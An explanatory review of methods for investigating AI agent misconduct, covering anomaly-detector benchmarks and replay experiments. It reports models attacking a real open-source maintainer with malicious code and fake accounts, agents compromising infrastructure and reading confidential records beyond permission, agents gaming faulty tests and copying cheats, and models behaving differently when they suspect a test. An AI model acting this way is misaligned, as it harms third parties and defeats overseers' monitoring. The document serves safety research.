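An outside trigger explains when agents acted, but it doesn't excuse what they did. An agent that loses its files in an outage and opens a colleague's confidential records to continue its work is still acting without permission. The same applies to agents that react to a moderator on a wiki, a case described later. Investigators need to judge reactions by a rule that applies whatever the trigger was.

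*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gives such a rule for agents whose request times out. The agent can't tell whether the server carried out the request, so a retry might repeat an action such as a payment. The paper counts a retry as justified only if there is proof that the first request did not go through, or if the request carries a key that lets the server recognise a repeat. Any other retry counts as a mistake, even though the timeout prompted it.

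They also found that small changes in wording can determine how an agent reacts. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in only 10 of 40 decisions when a second, irrelevant key was labelled "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when that key was labelled "Alternative key string". Two operators running the same model during the same outage could therefore find quite different behaviour in their logs.

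In the file store example, suppose the transcripts show that, of the 50 extra calls per agent each hour, 45 were permitted lookups of lost records and 5 were for records unrelated to the agents' tasks. Difference-in-differences may correctly attribute all 50 to the outage, but the forty agents would still have made 200 improper requests an hour.

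## What benchmark tests of anomaly detectors found

Nobody can read every transcript from a large fleet of agents, so researchers have built detectors that flag suspicious runs automatically. To test a detector, they run agents many times, cause faults in some runs or wait for faults to occur, and label each run as normal or faulty. They then divide the runs into three sets. They train the detector on the training set, choose its alarm threshold on the validation set, and measure its performance on a separate test set.

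Suppose a test set contains 100 normal and 100 faulty runs, and a detector flags 80 of the faulty runs and 20 of the normal ones. Its precision is 80%, because 80 of its 100 alarms are real. Its recall, the share of faulty runs that it flags, is also 80%. Researchers often combine the two in a single score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is 0.80 in this example. A detector that flags only the run it scores as most anomalous has a very low F1, because its recall is 1%. Flagging all 200 runs gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67, and some published results are no better than that.

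### Learning the normal sequence of events

The detector in *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) records each run as a sequence of events, such as an agent starting, calling a model or using a tool. A neural network called an autoencoder compresses the sequence into a short list of numbers, then reconstructs the original from that list. Because the network was trained only on normal runs, it reconstructs unfamiliar ones badly, and the detector uses the size of the error as the anomaly score.

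One autoencoder uses measurements of each agent's work, such as how long the agent took and how much text it processed. Another uses the text the models wrote, converted into numbers. A third combines the compressed output of these two.

The researchers tested the system on seven applications. Each had more than 2,000 normal runs, plus validation and test sets of 200 runs, half of them faulty. The researchers compared the system with GPT-4o, which they asked to judge the same runs, and with LogBERT, an older detector that uses only the order of log events. The false alarm rate in the table is the share of normal runs that a detector flagged.

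| Fault | Combined autoencoder: F1 | False alarm rate | GPT-4o: F1 | False alarm rate | LogBERT: F1 | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 0.73 | 12% | 0.33 | 6% | 0.32 | 41% |
| Biased answers | 0.66 | 33% | 0.91 | 11% | 0.64 | 87% |
| Hostile instructions in the user's request | 0.80 | 24% | 0.75 | 49% | 0.67 | 72% |
| Hostile web page | 0.94 | 6% | 0.68 | 87% | 0.96 | 5% |
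| False material in the agents' database | 0.54 | 65% | 0.81 | 30% | 0.77 | 40% |

No method was best at detecting every kind of anomaly. The hostile web page made agents repeat the same steps, which changed the sequence of events so much that LogBERT caught nearly every case. False material in the database changed what the agents wrote but not how they worked. The text-only autoencoder scored 0.71 on these cases, and adding measurements of time and text volume lowered the score to 0.54. Flagging everything would have scored higher than that, and slightly higher than the 0.66 for biased answers.

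The table covers seven fault scenarios, because three kinds of hostile request share one row. Across the seven, the combined detector flagged an average of 77% of faulty runs and 27% of normal ones. It took about 0.06 seconds per decision, while the fastest methods based on language models took more than eight seconds. Solomon and colleagues also had a language model classify each suspicious run, with "harmless" as one option, which cut the false alarm rate by about 60% on average. This suggests using the fast detector on every run and the language model only on the runs that the detector flags. However, the language model often labelled attacks as ordinary invented facts, so it isn't a reliable way to tell an attack from a mistake.

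### Checking a graph of who did what

A sequence of events doesn't always show which agent influenced which, so *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) represents a run as a graph. The nodes are agents and tools, and the edges are the messages and calls between them. The system draws the connections that the configuration allows before the run starts, then adds the ones that occur as it proceeds.

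The system then checks the graph's nodes, edges and paths. At a node, it checks whether an agent keeps to its role, for instance by using only the tools it should. At an edge, it checks whether a message contains instructions that change the task without authority. Language models make most of these judgments. Finally, the system compares whole paths through the graph with a library of risky paths. If a path matches, the system repeats the node and edge checks with a lower alarm threshold, and if these still find nothing, it passes the case to a person.

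The path check is meant to catch collective anomalies, in which every step looks acceptable by itself, but it can only catch risky paths identified beforehand. He et al. considered flagging every path outside the predicted normal ones, but expected too many false alarms. Instead, they had a language model propose risky paths and security experts revise them.

The evidence for this design is thin. The researchers tested it on an email assistant with three agents and on Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system from Microsoft. The detector caught two staged attacks on the first and one on the second. In the email assistant, the attacks followed the same route through the graph as legitimate replies, so the detector had to recognise them from the content of the messages and calls. The paper gives no precision, recall or F1, so its case studies show that the method can work, but not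 how often it would miss an attack or flag ordinary work.

### Profiling the order and content of tool calls

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses less information than the other two designs. Its detector needs only the tool calls that pass through a network gateway, with their inputs and outputs. It doesn't need the agent's instructions or reasoning, which an outside investigator may not have.

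One test agent directs patients to hospital departments. It first fetches a list of symptom keywords, then asks for recommended departments, then collects a checklist from each. The system uses past normal runs to work out which tools come before others and which can run in either order. For a patient with ankle pain and anxiety, the agent may contact orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order, but only after it has a recommendation. The system also splits each run into short units, such as the steps that lead to orthopaedics, and a language model summarises the conditions for each unit. If past patients with knee pain and arm pain went to orthopaedics, those symptoms become conditions for going there.

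A new run has to pass two checks. The detector flags any unit whose order of calls it has not seen before. If the order is familiar, a language model checks whether the content fits the conditions. A run would fail the second check if the agent sent a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

The benchmark has 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for each of two agents, the hospital agent and one that submits purchase requests. Half the abnormal traces have calls in an unfamiliar order, and the other half have a familiar order but mismatched content. The researchers also gave the task directly to five language models and compared each with a version of their system built on that model.

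| Language model | Hospital F1: model alone | With profiles | Purchasing F1: model alone | With profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.93 |

Profiles helped every model. For the purchasing agent, all five versions with profiles caught all 150 traces with an unfamiliar order and between 64 and 130 of the 150 with mismatched content. GPT-OSS-120B caught 13 of the mismatched traces without profiles and 130 with them, probably because it had no other way to know which department handles which purchase.

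Liu and colleagues also tested the system at a technology company, where staff staged attacks on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. The system caught 132 of the 140 runs in which the staff had disturbed the path. The paper doesn't report how many normal runs it flagged in that test.

The method suits these agents because they follow fixed workflows. An agent that writes software or does research will often call its tools in a new order, and the first check would flag it each time. The method is also vulnerable to misconduct in the baseline. By design, new data can add to the learned relationships but never remove any, so if a past run with misconduct gets in, its order of calls remains acceptable permanently.

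### MAADBench: 25 detectors on the same data

Each of these studies tested its own detector on its own data. *MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) instead tested 25 methods on the same runs, with a label for every step.

The runs come from a puzzle game modelled on an escape room. An observer agent must find the real clue among decoys, and another agent solves the mathematics or programming problem in it. A third uses the answer to adjust an instrument. In rooms with several puzzles, a planner chooses which to attempt next, and a bad choice can make the others unsolvable. A program generates most of the game and its answers, and takes the remaining problems from collections with known answers. It can therefore label each step as right or wrong without a human or a language model.

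The researchers tested five models on 200 rooms each, with and without tools: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. They ran all but Opus at three levels of randomness. In total, the runs produced 5,200 traces and cost $394. The game was hard, with Opus solving 48% of its rooms and GPT-4.1 solving 17%.

The detector tests used 17,180 steps, about a fifth of them faulty. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty step a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

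| What the detector had to learn from | Best method | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | Gemma 4, a language model asked to judge | 0.60 |
| Correct steps only | DOMINANT, which reconstructs a graph of the run | 0.70 |
| Labels for 5% of the faults | DeepSAD, a neural network | 0.80 |
| All labels | XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 0.88 |

Learning only from correct steps is closest to what an investigator does with a clean baseline. Of the six methods tested this way, only DOMINANT scored above 0.60. BlindGuard, which was designed for multi-agent systems, scored 0.42, so it tended to rate correct steps as more suspicious than faulty ones.

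DOMINANT's overall score of 0.70 overstates how well it detects errors. When Ma and colleagues scored each kind of step separately, it got between 0.26 and 0.59, so its overall score must come from telling kinds of step apart. Agents got the final calculation wrong about 43% of the time, but the check on whether a puzzle was solved only 0.5% of the time. A detector can therefore get a good overall score by rating every calculation as more suspicious than every check, even if it can't tell a right calculation from a wrong one. This is the task-mix problem from the denied-access example, and splitting the score by kind of step exposes it in the same way. XGBoost did better, averaging 0.78 across the kinds of step.

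The supervised scores may also be too high because the researchers split the data at random by step, so steps from one run could end up in both the training and test sets. For XGBoost and similar methods, the description of each step included everything the agents had written up to that point, which made neighbouring steps look much alike. Keeping each run entirely in one set would have been a stricter test.

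### Faults that depend on other steps

Faults that depended on how the puzzles affected each other were the hardest to detect. For the planner's choices, the 25 methods had an average AUROC of 0.51, about the same as guessing. With labels, however, XGBoost reached 0.87. The four versions of Gemma given no examples scored between 0.19 and 0.36, so they usually rated bad plans as less anomalous than good ones.

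Mistakes also spread between agents. If the observer picks a decoy, the agents after it work from the wrong clue. When several steps in one puzzle failed, the methods on average caught 29% of the first faults, 47% of those in the middle and 29% of the last. An investigator who starts from the alarms will therefore often start in the middle of a chain and have to trace the faults back to the first. However, the chain itself didn't make first faults much harder to catch, as recall on them was at most four percentage points lower than when the same kinds of step failed alone.

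A fault can also leave the result unchanged. Depending on the model, 8% to 30% of the faulty steps occurred in puzzles that the agents still solved, so an operator who checked only final results would miss those faults.

Ma and colleagues conclude that designing detectors specifically for multi-agent systems helps, but the evidence is mixed. G-Safeguard, which models how messages pass between agents, scored 0.83 with all labels, lower than two general methods that don't model messages. With 5% of the faults labelled, it tied with DeepSAD, another general method. Information about what faults look like seems to help detection more than information about which agents message each other, at least in a game where the agents act in a nearly fixed order.

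### Why a new model can make a baseline expire

The five models failed in different ways. DeepSeek-R1 chose the wrong clue 54% of the time, while the others did so less than 3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 never made a planning error, but GPT-5.4 made one in about a third of its choices. A detector trained only on DeepSeek-R1's runs would have had no examples of planning errors.

Normal output also differs between models. According to the benchmark's cost figures, DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 1,270 tokens (pieces of words) per call and GPT-5.4 about 240. Ordinary DeepSeek-R1 runs would therefore look extreme against a GPT-5.4 baseline, while a GPT-5.4 agent could write three times as much as usual and still be well below a DeepSeek-R1 baseline.

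The model behind the agents affected some detectors more than others. The AUROC of one version of Gemma, used as a detector, varied by nearly 0.38 across the five models. Detectors trained on labelled faults were much more stable, but their training data included runs from all five models, so the test doesn't show how well they would work on a sixth. Dubey's experiment, described earlier, is better evidence on that question because its monitor had not been trained on runs from the new model. The monitor raised false alarms on most of that model's healthy runs.

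Other changes can make a baseline obsolete. Solomon and colleagues found that their detector needed retraining after the operator replaced a tool, but usually not after the task changed to one with a similar meaning. Retraining took about an hour on an ordinary processor. Collecting new normal runs takes longer, and until an operator has enough of them, the system has no valid baseline. One remedy is to run a fixed set of test tasks on the new model before releasing it. MAADBench works this way. Its puzzles stay available, so researchers can generate new labelled runs whenever a new model appears, at an average cost of about eight cents each. But test tasks only partly resemble real work, so a baseline built from them would still need updating.

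### Cases that look faulty but are not

Detectors also have to cope with activity that looks like a fault but is a normal response to events. *CloudAnoAgent* (Zou, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CloudAnoBench, a benchmark built around such cases. It covers cloud servers rather than agents, but the problem is the same. Each case has metrics, such as processor use and network traffic, and a log of events from the same period. In the "deceptive normal" cases, the metrics look alarming but the log shows a harmless cause. For example, use of the graphics processors may jump because someone has started a routine machine-learning job.

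The researchers' own detector, CloudAnoAgent, uses one language model to monitor the metrics. When that model detects something unusual, a second analyses the log entries from the same period, and a third makes a decision based on both. Fixed rules then check whether the metrics and the words in the log fit the proposed type of fault. If they don't, the third model decides again.

| Detector | Information used | Faulty cases flagged | Normal cases cleared |
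|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Metrics | 0% | 100% |
| K-means clustering | Metrics | 100% | 0% |
| Hand-written rules | Metrics | 100% | 35% |
| GPT-4o asked directly | Metrics and logs | 98% | 76% |
| CloudAnoAgent with GPT-4o, no rule check | Metrics and logs | 98% | 89% |
| CloudAnoAgent with GPT-4o and rule check | Metrics and logs | 100% | 98% |

Two of the methods that used only metrics gave the same answer in every case. The hand-written rules found every fault but raised false alarms on 65% of the normal cases. A routine job and a hijacked server can produce the same spike in the metrics, but the log shows which one caused it. GPT-4o used the log well even without the rest of the system.

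The size of the improvement is uncertain. *CloudAnoAgent* introduced the benchmark with only 49 cases, 19 faulty and 30 normal. The totals in the results imply that Zou and colleagues scored the older methods against different labels, with 29 cases counted as faulty and 20 as normal. They also didn't test GPT-4o on metrics alone, so the comparison changes both the method and the information it uses. The rule check covers a fixed list of fault types, and the benchmark contains only ten types, so the 100% detection rate for faulty cases may be too optimistic for faults not on the list.

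A language model also wrote the logs and put an explanation in each one, whereas real logs may lack the relevant entry. With agents, the source of an explanation matters too. An entry in the operator's task queue showing a large clean-up job is good evidence that a surge in deletions was harmless, but a message from the agent saying the same is much weaker evidence.

### What a high score means

Most of these test sets contain a far higher proportion of faults than an operator would see. Half of the runs in the LumiMAS tests were faulty, and Liu and colleagues, judging from their scores, used about 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces. Their best hospital detector caught 96% of abnormal traces and flagged about 3% of normal ones, for an F1 of 0.97. If only one trace in 1,000 were abnormal, the same detector would have a precision of about 3% and an F1 of about 0.05, because of the base-rate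 problem described earlier.

Comparing F1 scores from test sets with different shares of faults is therefore misleading. The best F1 in MAADBench was 0.59, well below 0.97, but with the same recall and false alarm rate it would have been about 0.70 if half the steps had been faulty. Recall and the false alarm rate are better to compare because they don't depend on the share of faults in this way.

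The researchers also set thresholds with information that operators rarely have. Solomon and colleagues chose the threshold with the best F1 on a validation set in which half the runs had faults. When faults are that common, false alarms lower F1 only slightly, so the chosen threshold will probably be too low for routine monitoring. For MAADBench, Ma and colleagues let each method flag as many steps as there were faults in the test set, but finding out that number is part of an operator's problem.

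Faults that researchers injected were not consistently easier to detect than faults that arose naturally. In the LumiMAS tests, the combined detector did better on two kinds of attack than on invented facts and bias, but worse on false material in the database. The invented facts and bias were not entirely natural either, because the researchers designed applications to bring them out. How much a fault changes the recorded behaviour seems to matter more than its origin. The faults in MAADBench did arise naturally, but they were honest mistakes. None of these benchmarks tests whether a detector can recognise agents that break rules on their own initiative to reach a goal, which is what an investigator of misconduct most needs to know.

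In 2020 Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh of the University of California, Riverside, argued that flawed benchmarks had created an illusion of progress in detecting anomalies in time series, such as records of server load. Many anomalies in the popular datasets were so obvious that a single line of code could find them. Other anomalies had wrong labels, and some datasets contained far more anomalies than is realistic.

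Many papers in that field also used a generous scoring rule called point adjustment, under which a whole anomalous stretch counts as detected if the detector flags any moment within it. Suppose a record of 10,000 minutes contains ten anomalous stretches of 100 minutes each, and a detector raises alarms at random in 2% of minutes. It has an 87% chance of raising at least one alarm in any given stretch. With point adjustment, its recall is therefore about 87%, its precision 83% and its F1 0.85. Without the adjustment, its F1 is 0.03.

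Later benchmarks tried to fix these problems. Ma and colleagues cite TSB-AD (2024), which addresses poor datasets, biased measures and how researchers tune detectors. The agent benchmarks described here mostly score whole runs or single steps, so point adjustment doesn't affect them, but obvious anomalies still might. In the hospital data of Liu and colleagues, normal traces average 4.7 tool calls, traces with an unfamiliar order 3.4, and traces with mismatched content 6.6. A rule that only counts calls might catch many of the abnormal traces, so researchers should report how well such a rule does before they credit a more complicated detector.

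## Experiments that rerun agents with one condition changed

Even a perfect detector can't show why an agent did something. The most direct way to find out is to rerun the agent with one condition changed and see whether its behaviour changes. Investigators create the comparison group themselves, so they don't need logs from a normal week.

Suppose an agent deleted a customer's files, and an investigator suspects that a note about storage being nearly full prompted the deletion. In a sealed copy of the system, the investigator runs the agent 200 times with the note and 200 times without it. The agent deletes files in 60 runs with the note (30%) and in 12 without it (6%). The difference is 24 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 31. Only the note differs between the groups, so an outage or a new mix of tasks can't explain the result.

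Each condition needs many runs because the output of language models is partly random, so the same starting point can lead to different behaviour. The unchanged condition has to be rerun too, because regression to the mean will usually make a rerun milder than the original incident even if nothing has changed.

Everything except the condition being tested has to stay fixed, including the model version, the instructions, the harness, the tools and permissions, the files and messages the agent can read, and the rule for labelling the results. The length of the run also has to stay fixed, which is easy to overlook. In one of the tests described below, Opus 4.8 reached its text limit before its turn limit in 153 of 200 runs, so it had less opportunity to misbehave than the other models.

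Investigators rerunning a group of agents also have to decide whether to replay the other agents' original messages or run the whole group live. Replaying the messages word for word measures how the change affects one agent. The other agents can react in a live run, but each run of the whole group then counts as only one observation.

### How many reruns a rare behaviour needs

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Showing that a change made the behaviour less common takes many more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p to q at the conventional 5% level, each group needs about

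n = 7.84 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)².

| Rate of the behaviour | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Runs per group to detect a fall to half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 55 |
| 10% | 29 | 430 |
| 1% | 299 | 4,700 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 47,000 |

If the behaviour doesn't appear in a few runs, that is only weak evidence that it is rare. When none of n runs shows it, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, which is 12% for 25 runs.

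UK AISI's optstop tool keeps running an evaluation until the estimate is precise enough, which saves runs. Investigators shouldn't instead stop as soon as a difference looks convincing, because checking repeatedly produces false alarms, just as testing many measures does.

Another way to save runs is to start the replay just before the agent misbehaved. The result then applies only to agents that have already reached that point. An agent might attack in 80% of replays from that point but reach it in only 1% of full runs.

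### AISI's replays of its July 2026 incident

UK AISI gave Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills, a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The test was deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off (UK AISI, *Incident Report*). In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

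The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise, so it might have sincerely mistaken real people for fictional ones. The original log wasn't enough to determine this, because it showed only what the model did with the information it had at the time.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested the explanation by changing that information. A long run contains more text than a model can read at once, so the harness sometimes replaces the history with a summary. The researchers took a summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They made up to 16 edits to it, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet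 access generated the tool replies. They ran 25 replays for each of nine numbers of edits, ranging from 0 to 16.

Telling the model that its target was real did not lower the attack rate. Even with all 16 edits, it continued the attack in every replay. The researchers also asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise. With about four edits, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

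Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 edits did have a large effect. The model then continued in only 3 of 25 replays, or 12% (with a confidence interval of roughly 4% to 30%). This shows that the replay method could detect an effect of editing the summary. An operator would normally put such a rule in the instructions, where it might work better, so the 12% may not apply to ordinary use.

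The model may have known it was harming someone and carried on anyway, or a direct question may have made it consider evidence that it had ignored while working. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm. Järviniemi and colleagues favour a third explanation, which they call motivated reasoning. When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad arguments for the answer that would let it carry on. In 90% of its answers, for example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human developers keep such a file. The researchers found no clearly invalid arguments for the opposite answer. They acknowledge that their evidence about the underlying cause in training is indirect.

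The researchers also put other models in the same situation. Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including Mythos 5, often attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said the attack would harm a real person. This result depended partly on the question, because only three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their behaviour when asked just whether the maintainer was real. The other models inherited a summary of Mythos 5's work, so these replays show whether they would continue an attack that another model had planned, not whether they would have planned it.

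### Where the replay starts

Anthropic ran its own replays, and one result seems to contradict AISI's. The share of replays in which the model started the attack fell from 83% to 13% when researchers first edited its notes to warn that its actions could harm real people, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026).

The starting point probably explains most of the difference. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of Anthropic's replays, and in 5% when researchers inserted evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic called this "momentum", because the model's progress notes made its plan look already approved. AISI's replays began when the malicious code was almost ready to submit, so they more closely resemble Anthropic's replays of an attack under way. The edits were also worded differently, which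 may explain part of the difference.

An investigator who replays an incident from a single point could therefore conclude that a warning works or that it doesn't, depending on the point. Starting from several points in the same transcript would be better. The choice of point also affects comparisons between models. From one point, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays and three other models did so in 0% to 13%, as Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. AISI found a smaller gap for some models when those models took over an attack that was further along.

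### When the model suspects a test

All 225 of AISI's replays of Mythos 5 came from one transcript, so they show little about other situations. To see whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises. Each exercise began with a summary of failed attempts to solve it. The researchers counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. They also searched the models' reasoning for statements that the tool results were fake.

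| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

For Mythos 5 and Opus 5, the last column comes from 100 additional runs.

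A model that detects the simulation may attack more readily because it expects no harm, which would make the measured attack rate too high. GPT-6 Astra usually identified the simulation correctly, as the tool results in these tests were fake, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the replays.

A model may also suspect that researchers are testing its conduct, and behave better as a result. Mythos 5 mentioned this possibility in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic's newer models mentioned it far more often, and they also attacked far less. The improvement could come from better training or from better recognition of tests, and this experiment can't separate the two. Splitting the runs by whether the model mentioned a test wouldn't separate them either, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down.

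The low rates also have different causes. Opus 5's stated reasons for not attacking were mostly the limits of the exercise or the harm an attack would cause. GPT-5.5's were mostly practical obstacles, so its 0% rate partly reflects what it could do and might rise if attacks became easier.

A model that believes it is in a simulation can still cause real harm. In the original incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated. The AISI researchers point out that OpenAI has found its models reasoning that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic. They recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

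A simulator also can't fully reproduce the original surroundings. In the replays, it based plausible replies on the old transcripts, but the real maintainer and other users might have responded differently. Such small differences can matter a great deal, as an experiment on cheating described below showed.

### OpenAI's comparison of two set-ups

During OpenAI's July 2026 incident, its agents were running in a research set-up with a short general prompt and without the safeguards that customers' agents have. OpenAI later built a test to measure how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure outside its task during a security evaluation, and used it to compare the research prompts with the harness and system prompt of Codex, its coding product.

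OpenAI reports that, in preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of the baseline with the Codex set-up. Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI describes a drop of more than 100-fold but attributes it to ChatGPT's harness and system prompt.

OpenAI reports the reduction only in relative terms, without the baseline rate or the number of runs. If models compromised infrastructure in 20% of runs in the research set-up, a 100-fold drop would bring the rate to 0.2%. Ruling out a higher rate would take about 1,500 production runs with no cases. The wording "can drop" also suggests that the reduction may have been smaller in some conditions.

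Even if the figure is accurate, it doesn't show which change caused the drop. The Codex prompt tells the model to stay within bounds, while the harness may change which tools the model has and how it uses them. A production prompt may also make a model more cautious because it is longer or looks less like a test. To separate the effects of the harness and the prompt, OpenAI could run all four combinations of old and new harness with old and new prompt.

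| | Research prompt | Production prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Research harness | Baseline | Effect of the prompt alone |
| Production harness | Effect of the harness alone | Both together |

OpenAI could separate the effect of the prompt's wording from the effect of its length by adding a condition with an equally long prompt that doesn't mention staying within bounds.

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all use of the internal research model behind most of the incident, so it may have run these tests on a different model. If so, the result shows how a production set-up affects that other model, which may not have the same tendencies as the original.

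OpenAI also ran the reviewing model from its Codex product on recorded runs from the incident, and the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. This is a useful test of the reviewer, but the agents weren't rerun, so it can't show what they would have done after the reviewer blocked them, such as giving up or trying another route.

### How cheating spreads between agents

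Experiments can also change what agents see of each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 such experiments with 20,111 agents and six frontier models. Vaid preregistered them by recording the plan in advance. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. They could pass that test only by writing code that gamed it, which their instructions forbade. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault.

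Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. The team instructions also contained an extra sentence stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, 4 of 68 did. An investigator who compared teams with single agents and overlooked the sentence would have wrongly attributed the difference to teamwork.

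Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of agents whose record contained only honest work. The records in this experiment came from live teammates, so part of the gap could exist because some problems made whole teams more likely to cheat. A more controlled comparison gave groups of 78 agents records with a fixed number of accepted cheats. Increasing that number from zero to one raised cheating from 44% to 96% in GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

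Across ten comparisons, Vaid reports an odds ratio of 119 for cheating. The odds are the chance of cheating divided by the chance of not cheating, so a rate of 4% has odds of 1 to 24. Multiplying these odds by 119 gives about 5 to 1, or a rate of 83%, which is about 21 times as high, not 119 times.

Other experiments changed only the cheat's label. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. The record may influence agents both by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by showing them how to do it, and rejecting a cheat removes only the suggestion.

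Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours. One agent in each network cheated by design. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

This gap is weaker evidence of cause than the results of the experiments with planted records. Vaid chose the first cheater's position, but the spread of cheating determined which agents later had cheating neighbours. In some networks, honest agents also posted warnings about the faulty test. After three rounds, cheating had reached 12% with warnings and 30% without them. Warnings reduced both the number of cheating neighbours and the amount of cheating, so combining the two kinds of network would exaggerate the neighbours' influence. The effect also depended on the task. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

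### Comparing exposed and unexposed agents

In the logs of a real incident, investigators may want to compare agents that saw a piece of misconduct with agents that didn't. Vaid's results suggest that investigators should count an agent as exposed if it read the misconduct, even if a reviewer had already rejected the misconduct. This requires logs of what each agent read as well as what it wrote.

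An agent that has seen an accepted cheat on one problem can remain more likely to cheat on the next. When given a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its record had been empty. Investigators should therefore trace exposure through each conversation, since the effect seems much weaker when a fresh agent takes over.

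If exposed agents worked on problems their teammates had failed to solve, the unexposed agents should have seen similar failures. Otherwise an analyst will attribute the effect of those failures to the cheat. In one experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty.

Unexposed agents may also become exposed partway through, which creates the interference problem described earlier. Experimenters can avoid this by assigning whole teams to one condition and keeping the teams apart. Statistical power then depends more on the number of separate teams than on the number of agents. Cheating reached 34% in Vaid's randomly linked networks and 26% in clustered ones, but with only 12 networks, the experiment had little power to show whether the difference was real.

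Investigators who rerun agents after an incident should use the agents' original messages where they can. In one of Vaid's tests, agents copied cheats in 48 of 84 cases when other agents had written them, but in only 11 when the experimenters had. Invented messages could therefore lead investigators to greatly underestimate how easily the behaviour spread.

### METR's proposals for investigations after an incident

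A single bad action doesn't show that a model tends to behave badly. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that the model may have had benign reasons for the action, and that closer study of worrying behaviour has usually found a benign explanation. Investigators therefore need to measure the model's propensity, meaning how likely it is to act a certain way in given circumstances.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents* on July 28, 2026. METR proposes that outside investigators run every model involved in an incident and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. According to The Decoder, it wants them to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misconduct, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes.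 They would also need complete transcripts or environments, and interviews with staff. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests narrower ones first to establish basic facts.

After OpenAI's incident, outside investigators could not query the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. Shutting down a dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but investigators then have only the existing logs unless the developer keeps a secure copy for experiments. A related model is a poor substitute, since models from the same company behaved very differently in AISI's tests.

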